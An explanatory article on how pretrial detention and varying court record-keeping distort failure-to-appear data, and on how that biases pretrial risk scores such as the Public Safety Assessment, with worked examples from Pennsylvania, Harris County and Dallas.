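# How pretrial detention distorts failure-to-appear data and the risk scores built on it

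## Bail decisions, court dates and the failure-to-appear label

Pretrial detention means holding an arrested person in jail before a court has decided the case. In the United States, a judge may order detention or set bail that the person cannot pay, and one long-standing reason for doing either is to make sure the defendant comes to court. Many courts now also give the judge a risk score, a number that estimates from the defendant's history how likely they are to miss a court date if released. Researchers build these scores from old case files, but judges had jailed some of the people in those files before trial. Nobody saw whether those people would have come to court from home, yet many files list them as having appeared because jail staff brought them. This distorts both the scores and the studies that check whether the scores are accurate and fair.

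### From arrest to trial

After an arrest and booking, the defendant goes before a judge or magistrate for a bail hearing. The judge can release the defendant on only a promise to return, called release on recognizance, or under supervision, with conditions such as regular check-ins, drug tests or an electronic monitor. The judge can also set money bail, a sum the defendant must put up before leaving jail, or order detention until trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes these options and adds that because the law presumes defendants innocent, courts should reserve detention for those at greatest risk of missing court or committing another crime.

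A defendant given money bail goes home if they can pay it, or can pay a bond agent a nonrefundable fee to cover it. Otherwise they stay in jail, although no judge ordered detention. Most long detention in felony cases seems to happen this way. According to a 2015 Vera Institute of Justice report cited in *Defining Flight Risk* (Gouldin, 2018), a law review article on what courts mean by that phrase, only one in ten felony defendants who spent the whole pretrial period in jail was there because a judge had denied bail. The rest could not afford the amount.

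Police in New York arrested Kalief Browder when he was sixteen, and a judge set bail at $3,000, more than his family could raise at the time. They eventually found the money, but by then he was being held as an alleged probation violator. He spent three years in the Rikers Island jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before the charges were dropped. Gouldin thinks he was never likely to flee.

More than two-thirds of the people in American jails are awaiting trial (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*). Bail rules differ by state and keep changing. Illinois has abolished cash bail, and a ruling allowed Harris County, Texas, to keep its cashless bail policy for misdemeanours (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). But Connecticut's pretrial detention rates have not changed since the state passed a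 bail reform nine years ago (Whiting, 2026, *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*).

### What a risk score is

A pretrial risk assessment tool is a formula that uses a few facts about a defendant to estimate how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again while on release. Release programmes were using point scales by the 1970s. An evaluation of one in New York in 1974 found that 34.5 percent of defendants in the riskiest band missed at least one court date, against 7.7 percent in the safest. About two-thirds of the riskiest band therefore attended every date, which is normal for such scores. A high score identifies a group that misses court more often than others, though most of its members may still attend.

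The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-documented current tools. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The PSA uses nine facts, including age, pending charges, past convictions and past missed court dates, to produce separate estimates for failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for the failure-to-appear estimate, and the whole calculation fits in a small table.

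| Fact about the defendant | Points towards the failure-to-appear score |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| One failure to appear in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more in the past two years | 4 (instead of 2) |
| Any failure to appear older than two years | 1 |

The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a score from 1 to 6. A defendant with a pending charge, an old conviction and one missed court date last year has four points and a score of 4. A second missed date last year would raise the total to six and the score to 5. Past failures to appear can supply five of the seven points, so researchers are predicting missed court dates mainly from the same kind of record. A defendant who was jailed throughout an earlier case is unlikely to have points for missed dates in that case, whether or not they would have missed court if released.

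Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's research review *Man and Machine* (2026) found that most risk assessment tools in use rely on classical statistics and that few use machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to be logistic regression results rounded to whole numbers. Logistic regression is a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to several facts at once.

In most places that use the PSA, staff look up the nine facts and software then calculates the scores, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. A local policy pairs each score with suggested release conditions. Judges can ignore these suggestions and often do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial decisions.

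Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that over 60 percent of Americans live in a jurisdiction that uses a pretrial risk score. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) statewide, and counties were still adopting it in 2024, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA*. TechShare's *Public Safety Assessment* describes how a vendor in Texas built the PSA into magistrates' software so that they see the score when making a decision. Courts and researchers also continue to validate the scores by checking them against local outcomes. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) did this with 4,570 cases from one South Dakota county. Every such check depends on what the local court recorded as a failure to appear.

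### What counts as failing to appear

Release programmes have measured failure to appear in many ways, even though a defendant is either in the courtroom or not. When a federal office surveyed programmes in the early 1970s, the 51 that answered used 37 different measures, according to *Failure-to-Appear* (Kirby, 1979), a bulletin on how to measure it.

Mississippi and South Dakota count a defendant who reaches a nine o'clock hearing at eleven as a failure to appear. Georgia, Nebraska and Oklahoma may excuse a person who comes within a set number of days, according to R Street's policy brief *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively*. Elsewhere the result can depend on the judge. *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, 2022) found that courts usually define failure to appear by the issue of a warrant, and that some judges sign the warrant at once while others wait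 until the end of the day or longer. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* defines the PSA's failure-to-appear outcome as a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Under that definition, the defendant who arrives at eleven has a failure recorded if the judge signed a warrant at once, but not if the judge waited. Indiana counts the failure even if the judge cancels the warrant when the defendant arrives, because the State of Indiana's *Pretrial Outcome Performance Measures* include recalled warrants.

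The failure-to-appear rate depends on the unit counted. Kirby works through a caseload of 200 released defendants who had 500 hearings between them. Twenty defendants missed a total of 30 hearings, so the rate is 10 percent per defendant and 6 percent per hearing. One can also report 1.25 missed hearings per 1,000 days, based on the defendants' 24,000 total days on release, which accounts for slower cases giving people more chances to miss a date. A database with one row per charge would distort the count further, since one missed hearing in a three-charge case could appear three times.

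The gap between the per-defendant and per-hearing rates is just as wide in real records. Kirby reports rates of 14 percent per defendant and 7 percent per hearing at three sites, and 10 percent and 3.4 percent in a study in Washington, D.C.

Clerks also differ in how they record missed court dates. A national bail study that Kirby draws on found that the minutes noted every absence in some courts and were sketchy in others. The study showed missed court dates rising between 1962 and 1971, but the apparent rise may have come from better record-keeping. Decades later, Kennedy and colleagues describe court data systems that often have no separate entry for a missed date, which makes it hard to tell warrants for missed dates from other warrants.

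All this makes the published rates difficult to compare. R Street collected the following.

| State | What the figure covers | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Defendants in four counties who missed at least one hearing | 39% (24% to 50% by county) |
| Colorado | Pretrial defendants in seven counties | 22.65% |
| Illinois | Warrants for missed court in 22 counties | 13.6% before the state ended cash bail, 12.5% after |
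| New York | Statewide, unit not given | 17% (16% in New York City, 20% upstate) |
| North Carolina | Cases in three counties, mostly traffic | About 1 in 6 |
| Texas | State courts, unit not given | 67% |

The fivefold gap between the failure-to-appear rates in Texas and Illinois seems much more likely to come from a difference in what the courts counted than from people in Texas skipping court that much more often. The Texas figure is probably best left out of comparisons until it is clear what it measures.

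Some of the spread may be real. In North Carolina, according to Kennedy and colleagues, about one defendant in five missed a date in traffic misdemeanours, one in ten in other misdemeanours and one in twenty in felonies, so a state that includes traffic cases will look worse than one that leaves them out. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?*, a study of released defendants in four Arizona counties, found that the likelihood of missing court also depended partly on which county handled the case, though every county in the state uses the same tool.

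Kirby also cautions in a footnote that a failure-to-appear rate has to be considered alongside the share of people released. Some release programmes picked only low-risk defendants, a small share of those arrested, and so reported few missed court dates. Others released more people and reported higher rates.

### Fleeing and merely missing court

Judges and lawyers tend to talk about "flight risk", which suggests a defendant heading for the border. Gouldin argues that this phrase and the failure-to-appear record both group together three kinds of behaviour that have little in common.

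True flight means leaving the jurisdiction. It usually takes money, and bringing the person back can be expensive enough that many places do not try. Local absconding means staying in the area but deliberately and persistently hiding from the court. Gouldin calls all other missed appearances low-cost nonappearance. The defendant may have forgotten the date, gone to the wrong courtroom, had no childcare, been unable to risk losing a shift, or been afraid. Some of these people miss court on purpose, but they are easy to find, and a phone call may be enough to bring them back.

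The last group appears to be by far the largest. Among felony defendants released in large urban counties in 2009, 83 percent made every court date. About 17 percent missed at least one, and most of those were back within a year. After a year, 3 percent of all those released were still missing. Kennedy and colleagues give 3 percent as the share among defendants who had missed a date, but this looks like an error in the denominator, since the long-term missing were a little over one in six of those who missed court. The 3 percent also doesn't measure how many people fled, because the statistics put a person who never left town in the same category as one who crossed the country, and a person may still be missing after a year only because nobody looked for them.

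It is uncertain how much of the rest is deliberate. Kirby cites two local studies that put the deliberate share of missed dates at 51 and 64 percent. But when New York's Criminal Justice Agency interviewed 193 defendants with warrants in the 1970s, half said they had not known when or where to appear, or that they had to return. Defendants with warrants have reason to say this. Another 13 percent said they were in a hospital or jail at the time, so detention in one case can create a failure to appear in another.

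Current tools give the same label to defendants who forget a court date and defendants who flee, so a judge who sees a score of 5 out of 6 cannot tell which outcome is more likely. Whether a defendant misses court also depends partly on the conditions of release. In a test in Coconino County, Arizona, 25 percent of defendants who got no reminder missed court, compared with 6 percent of those who spoke directly with a caller. People who answer the phone may be more reliable to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect of the calls, but other studies of reminders also found improvements.

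### Missing outcomes and contaminated outcomes

Let R = 1 if the defendant was free before trial and R = 0 if the defendant stayed in jail, whether by a judge's order or for lack of bail money. Let x be the recorded facts, such as age, charge and past convictions. Let Y(1) be what the defendant would do if released, with Y(1) = 1 for missing court and Y(1) = 0 for appearing. Everyone has a Y(1), including people who stayed in jail. The label in the file is Y. A risk tool is supposed to estimate the probability that Y(1) = 1 for a person with facts x.

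(Conventions vary. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, codes the favourable decision as 0 and so writes Y(0) for the same quantity.)

Suppose two men come before the same judge with the same charge, age and record, so x is identical for both. One man's sister comes to the hearing and promises to drive him to court. The judge releases him and jails the other man. The released man makes all his court dates, so Y(1) = 0 for him, but Y(1) is missing for the jailed man. Filling the gap with the released man's result could be wrong, because his sister may be the reason he came to court, and the file doesn't mention her. Her promise is unrecorded information, which the judge had but the data don't include.

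*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. Labels are selective when an earlier human decision determines whose outcomes are visible. The problem also arises in lending, where a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but the paper's main example is bail. It proposes a partial solution, called contraction, which uses the differences between lenient and strict judges.

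Deputies walk the man in jail into the courtroom on each court date, so the clerk has no missed dates to enter at the end of the case. His file shows no failure to appear (Y = 0), the same as the file of the man whose sister drove him. His outcome is contaminated because detention produced the entry. In the Pennsylvania records that Steging and Zbiegień studied, only 0.01 percent of defendants whom judges had denied bail have a failure to appear on file. A researcher who takes such entries at face value will conclude that the defendants judges worried about most are the most likely to come to court. Deleting the entries removes this error, but the researcher still does not know whether those defendants would have come to court if released.

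## How jail changes what the court record shows

Jails bring defendants to their hearings, and detention shortens the time in which a person could miss a date. It also pushes some people into pleas that end the case within days. Courts attach different conditions to release, and some mark absences differently depending on the condition. Most of these effects make the recorded rate of missed dates too low, but sometimes the jail causes a person to miss court, which makes the rate too high.

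### People held until the case ends

Pennsylvania puts its court dockets online. For *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions*, Williams and Kolter (2021) collected 89,751 of them from Philadelphia and Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. They found that nearly all of the 50 busiest magistrates demanded cash bail more readily from Black defendants than from white defendants who were equally likely to miss court. To make this comparison, they had to know who had missed court, which the dockets don't record consistently.

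So they searched the text of each docket for two patterns. The first was a bail revocation or forfeiture where the stated reason was an absence or a bench warrant, which is a judge's arrest order. The second was a bench warrant with a comment that the defendant did not appear. Only someone who had bail to lose can match the first pattern, so a defendant who never got out can be counted only through the second. The counting rule itself is therefore more likely to find absences among released people.

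In Allegheny County, 4.7 percent of released defendants had a recorded missed court date, against 0.3 percent of those who stayed in jail. The Philadelphia figures were 6.1 and 1.1 percent. The rates for released people may well be too low, since Williams and Kolter cite an earlier study of Philadelphia that found 25.8 percent. They also cite a study of Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County by Dobbie and colleagues, in which 12.1 percent of detained defendants missed court. That rate is far too high for people who stayed in jail, so the study's detained group most likely includes people who were released later.

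Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of treating such labels, using a version of the same dataset that runs to June 2020 and has 90,732 cases. They sorted the cases by bail status, a docket field that records what happened to the person's bail.

| Bail status | What it means | What the record shows | Does it reflect the person's own behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | The judge refused bail | 0.01% missed court | No |
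| Set | The judge named a sum and nobody paid it | 99.3% appeared (with partial posting) | No |
| Partial posting | Someone paid part of the sum | 99.3% appeared (with set) | No |
| Bond terminated | The bond ended, for example because the case closed or moved | 93.81% appeared | No, according to Steging and Zbiegień |
| Revoked, other reasons | The court withdrew bail over a different violation | Varies | No |
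| Revoked for missing court | The court withdrew bail over an absence | Missed court | Yes |
| Forfeited | The defendant lost the bail by missing a hearing | Missed court | Yes |
| Posted | The defendant paid or met other conditions | Varies | Yes |

The 0.01 percent figure equals one absence in 10,000 cases. A single absence would round to that only in a group of about 6,700 people or more, and Steging and Zbiegień do not give the number of cases in each status. It is safer to read the figure as "close to zero" than as a measured rate. They attribute the few absences to events such as escape or death, so some people recorded as failing to appear may have died in jail.

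Steging and Zbiegień group the "bond terminated" cases with the detained ones, reasoning that these defendants appeared because they were in jail. That looks doubtful, because 6.19 percent of them missed court, about the rate Williams and Kolter found among released people in Philadelphia. The rate for the whole dataset was 3.8 percent. If all these defendants had been in jail, their rate should be close to the 0.7 percent found among people who never paid bail, so many of them were probably free. Excluding the whole group therefore loses some real outcomes, but a researcher who keeps it will include some appearances that happened only because the defendant was in jail.

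### People held for part of the case

Many people spend days or weeks in jail and then go home while their case continues, so they do not fit the simple division into released (R = 1) and detained (R = 0). Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has detailed figures on these jail stays because a court-appointed team has monitored the county since 2020 under the settlement of a federal lawsuit over its bail system. Garrett, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Pretrial Reform in Harris County*, report that in 2015 about 73 percent of misdemeanour cases began with two days or less in jail, 13 percent with three to seven days and 14 percent with more than a week.

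Someone who leaves jail late has fewer chances to miss court. Suppose two men each have five hearings and a 7 percent chance of missing any hearing they are free to attend, the per-hearing rate that Kirby reported for three sites. One man is free for all five, and the other is in jail for the first three. If each hearing is independent, the first man has about a 30 percent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.93⁵), and the second has about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.93²). The two men are equally reliable, but the second looks about half as risky in a file that records only whether a person ever missed court. In practice the same people tend to miss several dates, so the real gap is smaller.

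Which part of the case a person spends free also matters. Among Harris County misdemeanour cases filed in 2022, half of all bond failures came within 37 days of the bond's approval. (A bond failure is a court's decision to forfeit or revoke the bond, whether for a missed date or for another reason.) Early hearings may be the easiest to miss, perhaps because people are still confused about dates and courtrooms. If so, a person who spends the first two months in jail avoids the period when missing court is most likely. Alternatively, the first weeks of freedom may be the risky ones whenever they begin, in which case late release only postpones the risk. The Harris County figures fit both explanations.

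Custody can also begin after release, as when police arrest a defendant on a new charge and the judge revokes the bond. Jail staff then bring the defendant to every later hearing, so the file may show a clean attendance record that covers three weeks of release and six months in jail. Steging and Zbiegień therefore treat these revocations as detained cases.

Kirby's rate per 1,000 days on release would correct for much of this, but it requires the dates each person entered and left jail. Williams and Kolter had no jail records to match with the dockets. They counted everyone whose bail status had moved past "set" as released, which put a man who paid on the first day in the same group as a man who paid after three months.

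### Cases that end in a quick plea

A defendant who cannot pay bail on a minor charge may be able to go home by pleading guilty. The usual offer is a sentence equal to the days already spent in jail. The plea closes the case, so there is no later hearing to miss.

In *ODonnell v. Harris County, Texas et al* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that before 2017 the county was detaining 40 percent of all people arrested only for misdemeanours. The behavioural research non-profit ideas42, which studied missed court dates for the county, reports, drawing on the findings in the lawsuit, that about 85 percent of those detained pleaded guilty the first time they came before a county judge. Their median case lasted 3.2 days from arrest to conclusion, and 72 percent of their cases ended within a week.

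A person who is detained before trial and has only one hearing attends it in custody, so the record shows perfect attendance. Someone who paid bail on the same charge might have several hearings over some months and could miss any of them.

Guilty pleas became much rarer when the jail began to release more people, which suggests that detention had contributed to them, although judges may also have set higher bail for people facing stronger evidence. According to Garrett and colleagues, the share of misdemeanour cases in which the defendant got out on a bond rose from 49 percent in 2015 to 85 percent in 2019, while the conviction rate fell from 60 to 27 percent. More than 99 percent of those convictions came from guilty pleas. New judges, a hurricane and a changing mix of charges complicate the comparison. However, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *2022 ODonnell Monitor Fifth Report*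 (2023) describes an independent University of Pennsylvania study of the period around the 2017 court order that also found sharp falls in guilty pleas and jail time.

Meanwhile, released defendants had longer cases. In 2015, 92 percent of Harris County misdemeanour cases ended within a year, but only 45 percent of those filed in 2020 did. The figure has since risen to more than 80 percent. The pandemic caused much of the delay, but people who don't need to plead guilty to get out of jail also have less reason to resolve their cases quickly.

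Some datasets leave out quick pleas. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, analysed 165,000 cases from a large urban prosecutor's office. Their sample excludes people who took a plea at arraignment, the first formal hearing, because the judge had no release decision to make. A person who pleaded guilty from jail a week later would still be in the sample, with no missed court dates. The choice of cut-off therefore changes how many detained people with perfect attendance are in the data.

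The PSA counts prior convictions, so a person who pleaded guilty to get out of jail may look riskier to the judge in their next case.

### Release conditions and how courts mark an absence

Defendants are released under different conditions, and in some courts the condition determines what counts as a failure to appear. *The link between bond forfeiture and pretrial release mechanism* (Clipper, Morris and Russell-Kaplan, 2017) follows 29,416 people booked into the Dallas County, Texas, jail in 2008 and compares four kinds of bond. With a commercial bond, a company guarantees the bail for a fee, and with an attorney bond, a lawyer does the same. With a cash bond, the defendant pays the full sum, which the court returns when the case ends. With a pretrial services bond, a county agency takes responsibility for the defendant, who pays nothing in advance.

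For commercial, cash and attorney bonds, the study counted a failure to appear when the judge issued a judgment nisi, a provisional ruling that begins collection of the bond and comes with a bench warrant. But Dallas County seldom tried to collect on pretrial services bonds. When a defendant on one of these bonds missed court, the judge usually held the bond "insufficient" instead, which county officials told the researchers was the best available sign of an absence. The recorded failure-to-appear rates were 23 percent for commercial bonds, 30 percent for cash, 34 percent for attorney bonds and 39 percent for pretrial services.

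Clipper and colleagues then matched each defendant with one who had a different type of bond but was similar in age, charges, criminal history and other recorded facts. Defendants with commercial bonds still missed court less often, by 10 to 15 percentage points depending on the comparison.

Part of this difference probably reflects real behaviour. Bond companies remind their clients of court dates, and relatives who co-signed the bond stand to lose money. The county's pretrial services department had a handful of officers that year and hardly supervised anyone.

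Part of the difference in recorded rates may come from how judges record absences. A judgment nisi commits the court to pursuing money, and a judge may hold off while finding out why the person was absent. According to the study, a defendant in one Dallas courtroom could miss many hearings before the judge forfeited the bond, while a judge in another might forfeit it at the first. If judges were quicker to hold a bond insufficient, because nothing expensive followed, then pretrial services clients would have a higher recorded rate even if they behaved the same as other defendants. Nobody can tell from these data how large that effect is.

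Bond companies can also have a client sent back to jail before a missed hearing. If a company thinks a client is about to disappear, it can file an affidavit asking to be released from the bond, and the court issues a warrant before the hearing. If the client is arrested in time, they come to court in custody and the file shows an appearance, so a person who would have missed court is counted as a success for commercial bonds.

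The study does test how sensitive its results are to unrecorded differences between the matched defendants. Such a difference would need to change the odds by a factor of at least 1.4, and on average 2.4, to overturn a finding. The test does not account for differences in how judges record the same absence.

Dallas also shows that the definition of Y(1), what a person would do if released, is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of release. The same man might attend every hearing if a bond company phones him but miss two without the calls. A model trained on released defendants reflects how people behaved under the mix of conditions that local judges happened to use.

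### When the jail causes the absence

Starting on 6 June 2017, a court order required the Harris County sheriff to release nearly all misdemeanour defendants within 24 hours, whether or not they could pay. County officials soon reported that in the first 17 days, 21 percent of the 1,275 people released without paying missed court, compared with 3.8 percent of those who could afford a bond (KVIA, *Harris County says court order on jail release is safety risk*). By October the county was reporting that courts had forfeited or revoked 45 percent of the sheriff's bonds, compared with 26 percent of the personal bonds that judges had granted to low-risk defendants (The Texas Tribune, *What's happening in Harris County now that the sheriff issues bail bonds?*, 2017).

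The Appeal's *Are Harris County Officials Trying to ‘Sabotage’ Bail Reform with Misleading Data?* reports a different explanation from public defenders. The courts had recently begun requiring misdemeanour defendants to return within one business day of booking, instead of about a week. The county's computer system still set the hearing seven days ahead. The defenders said that jail staff often read people the date on the screen, and that people believed the jailer over their paperwork.

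Even a defendant who had the right date could miss it, because release from the jail took as long as 20 hours. In emails that the reporters saw, public defenders discussed clients who had hearings that morning but were still being processed at 3:30 a.m., with another eight to twelve hours to wait, or until at least 11:30 a.m. One man was still in the jail at 7 a.m. when he received a bond with a court date that same day.

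Such a person has a bond on paper and so is recorded as released (R = 1). Because he isn't in the courtroom, he is also recorded as failing to appear (Y = 1), even though he is in the sheriff's building. This is the opposite of the usual contamination, and it affected people who could not pay, since those who could pay did not need the sheriff's bonds.

Ed Wells, the county's court manager, denied that confusion over dates explained the failures. He said that judges would reset a hearing if the paperwork had a different date, and that people missing court because they were still in processing was not "the norm at all". The public defenders cited cases but gave no count, so no one can know how much of the 45 percent the jail caused. The sheriff's group also differed in other ways. The county's risk tool had rated them higher, they got no reminders or supervision, and Hurricane Harvey scattered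 the courts in August.

Wells did accept another criticism, that the county counted one absence once for each charge with its own bond. Alex Bunin, the chief public defender, described a client with three charges who missed three dates and counted as nine failures. Counting bonds instead of people doesn't automatically raise the rate, because the total number of bonds goes up as well, but it gives more weight to people with several charges. If eight people with one charge each come to court and two people with three charges each do not, 20 percent of the people have missed court and 43 percent of the bonds count as failures. Bunin thought a small group of people, many of them homeless or seriously mentally ill, was largely responsible for the figure.

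Later data are consistent with some disorder in the system during those years. The one-year failure rate for personal bonds rose from 22 percent in 2015 to 41 percent in both 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the county introduced general order bonds, which release most people without a hearing, and the rate fell to 30 percent for both personal and general order bonds. Cash and commercial bonds stayed between 14 and 16 percent throughout. But new misdemeanour judges also took the bench after 2018, and the rate may have fallen because they forfeited fewer bonds.

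The true rate has remained in dispute. Garrett, Thompson and colleagues (2022) put the overall bond failure rate for 2020 at 22 percent in an earlier edition of *Monitoring Pretrial Reform in Harris County*. The Professional Bondsmen of Texas, a trade group whose members lost most of their misdemeanour business to the reform, said the failure-to-appear rate was over 80 percent (Fox 26 Houston's *More than 80% of Harris Co. residents charged with misdemeanors*). Fox 26 Houston's *Study shows misdemeanor bond reform has led to most defendants not showing* reported another count, based on a single week of dockets.

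| Period | What the rate counts | Rate | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 17 days, June 2017 | People released without paying who missed court | 21% | County |
| First 17 days, June 2017 | People who could pay who missed court | 3.8% | County |
| June to October 2017 | Sheriff's bonds forfeited or revoked | 45% | County |
| June to October 2017 | Judges' personal bonds forfeited or revoked | 26% | County |
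| Cases filed in 2018 | All posted bonds that failed within a year | 30% | Court-appointed monitor |
| A single week | Defendants ordered to appear who did not | Over 76% | Study reported by Fox 26 |
| January 2021 to August 2022 | Average failure-to-appear rate in 16 courts | Over 80% | Bail bond trade group |
| Cases filed in 2024 | All posted bonds that failed within a year | 25% | Court-appointed monitor |

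The monitor's 25 percent and the trade group's 80 percent measure different things. The monitor counts a failure only when a judge forfeits or revokes the bond, so absences that judges ignore are left out, and the trade group's complaint was that judges were ignoring absences. But the monitor's figure also includes bonds that judges revoked over new arrests. Garrett and colleagues themselves warn that bond failure may be a poor proxy for missed court.

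The highest figure, the trade group's, may include people who did not have to come to court. In the single-week study, the defendant was present in just under 16 of every 100 cases on the docket, while a little under 24 percent of defendants with an order to appear came. If everyone who came had such an order, only about two-thirds of the cases required the defendant to be there. Counting the whole docket would produce an absence rate of 84 percent, which is close to the trade group's number and would explain why that number is so far above all the others. This is an inference from two rounded figures. Since December 2020 the county's courts have had a uniform definition of failure to appear, which should eventually make the local figures easier to interpret.

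Being jailed in another county can cause the same kind of absence. The Harris County settlement lists detention by another jurisdiction as one of eleven barriers to coming to court. ideas42 includes it among the reasons for missing court that defendants gave in interviews for bail revocation hearings. By then, the court was already treating the absence as a possible violation.

When a jailed defendant misses a court date, the entry in the record depends on what the judge knows. A judge who learns that the defendant is in jail has no reason to issue a warrant, so a definition of failure to appear that requires one would exclude the absence. But a judge who knows only that the defendant is absent may issue a warrant. Under the rule that Williams and Kolter used in Pennsylvania, a bench warrant and a note that the defendant did not appear are enough to record a failure, wherever the defendant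 was. Some of the 1.1 percent of detained Philadelphia defendants with a missed date may be people the jail failed to bring to court, and others may have been released without anyone updating the docket.

### How detained people dilute the recorded rate

When a file gives everyone a label, the people in jail count as appearances and pull down the overall rate. If nobody in jail ever has a recorded absence, then

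recorded rate = share released × rate among those released.

The 165,000 cases that Jung and colleagues studied show how misleading the result can be. Judges released 69 percent of the defendants on a promise to return, and 15 percent of these missed court. They set bail for the other 31 percent. Of this group, 45 percent were eventually released and 9 percent missed court. Across all the cases, 13 percent of defendants missed court.

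The sentence is ambiguous, but the 9 percent must be a share of everyone with bail set, not only of those who got out, because only that reading matches the overall rate. It gives a total of 0.69 × 15 + 0.31 × 9, or 13.1 percent. Counting only those who got out gives 0.69 × 15 + 0.31 × 0.45 × 9, or 11.6 percent. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), which uses the same data, also gives 9 percent as the share of all defendants with bail set.

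The people who stayed in jail could hardly miss court, so nearly all the absences must be among the 45 percent who were released. Their failure-to-appear rate is 9 ÷ 45, or 20 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 19 to 21 percent. For every 1,000 defendants, the numbers work out as follows.

| Group | Defendants | Missed court | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
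| Released on a promise | 690 | 104 | 15% |
| Bail set, later released | 140 | 28 | 20% |
| Bail set, never released | 170 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone who was released | 830 | 132 | 16% |
| Everyone in the file | 1,000 | 132 | 13% |

Among the people who were actually free, defendants with bail set missed court more often than the others. Comparing 15 percent with 9 percent would lead a reader to conclude the opposite, that defendants with bail set are more reliable or that bail makes people come to court. The higher rate among those who were free does not mean that bail caused them to miss court, because judges presumably set it for people they already doubted. The 20 percent is also distorted in the ways described earlier, since these defendants spent part of the case in jail and had money at stake when they left. It gives no information about the 170 who never got out.

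The diluted figure works for estimating how many defendants will miss court overall, but not for estimating how a particular person would behave if released. Jung and colleagues wanted to estimate how many defendants would miss court if judges followed a simple rule based on age and past absences. The diluted figure suited that purpose because jailing people does reduce a court's absences. They estimated that the rule would let judges require bail from half as many defendants while the overall failure-to-appear rate rose only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent.

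Dilution also distorts comparisons over time, because the share of defendants held in jail changes. The Harris County figures from Garrett and colleagues include both the number of cases and the number of bonds, so readers can calculate the rate per case or per bond.

| Cases filed in | Released on a bond | Bond failures among those released | Bond failures among all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49% | 17% | 8% |
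| 2018 | 72% | 30% | 22% |
| 2024 | 82% | 25% | 21% |

From 2015 to 2018, the failure-to-appear rate nearly doubled among released people and nearly tripled across all cases. From 2018 to 2024, the rate among released people fell by five points. A file that labels every defendant would show a fall of only one point, because the county released more people over the same years.

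## The error from learning only from released defendants

Because jailed defendants lower the recorded failure-to-appear rate, a researcher may exclude them and train the tool only on released defendants, all of whom could have missed court. But judges released most of these people because they trusted them more than the defendants they jailed, possibly for reasons not recorded in the file.

The court wants to know how likely a person with a certain age, charge and record is to miss court. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained only on released defendants instead estimates how likely such a person is to miss court if a judge has already thought it safe to let them go.

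### The size of the error

Take a group of defendants who look alike on paper, so that x is the same for all of them. Let p be the share whom judges released and q1 the failure-to-appear rate of those released. Let q0 be the rate at which the detained members would have missed court if released, which nobody observes. The group's true risk is the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of people in each part:

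true risk = p·q1 + (1 − p)·q0.

A released-only model estimates q1. Subtracting the true risk gives the error:

q1 − [p·q1 + (1 − p)·q0] = −(1 − p)(q0 − q1).

The error is therefore the share detained multiplied by the gap between the detained and the released. The minus sign means the estimate is too low when the detained people would have done worse. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from the same equation and allow the gap to differ for every kind of defendant. The number of cases does not appear in the formula, so ten times as much data would measure q1 more precisely without changing the error.

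Suppose the group has 100 members and judges release 60 of them (p = 0.6). Twelve of the 60 miss court (q1 = 0.2). Of the 40 in jail, 16 would have missed court if released (q0 = 0.4). The true risk is 28 in 100, and the researcher's estimate depends on how they account for the 40 in jail.

| Treatment of the 40 detained people | Calculation | Estimated risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their would-be outcomes, if anyone knew them | (12 + 16) ÷ 100 | 0.28 | none |
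| Delete them (released-only model) | 12 ÷ 60 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Code them as appearing, as many court files do | (12 + 0) ÷ 100 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Code them as missing court | (12 + 40) ÷ 100 | 0.52 | +0.24 |

Deleting the detained people gives the smallest error here, and it would usually give a smaller error than coding them as appearing. Coding them as appearing is more accurate than deleting them only if they would have missed court less than half as often as the released defendants. If 20 percent of released defendants miss court, coding the detained people as missing court is more accurate than deleting them only if more than 60 percent of them would have done so.

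### Two groups in the wrong order

Suppose judges always release a second group of 100 people, and 24 of them miss court. Nobody in this group is in jail, so the released-only estimate is correct.

| Group | Share released | True risk | Released-only estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| B | 100% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Group A is riskier, but the model ranks group B as the higher risk. This reversed ranking matters more than the eight-point error by itself because courts tend to use scores to decide whom to detain or supervise first. A judge who relied on the model would be stricter with group B, although group A looks safer only because earlier judges jailed its riskier members.

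With a gap of 0.2 between detained and released people, the order flips only when judges detain more than a fifth of group A, which brings the group's estimate below 0.24.

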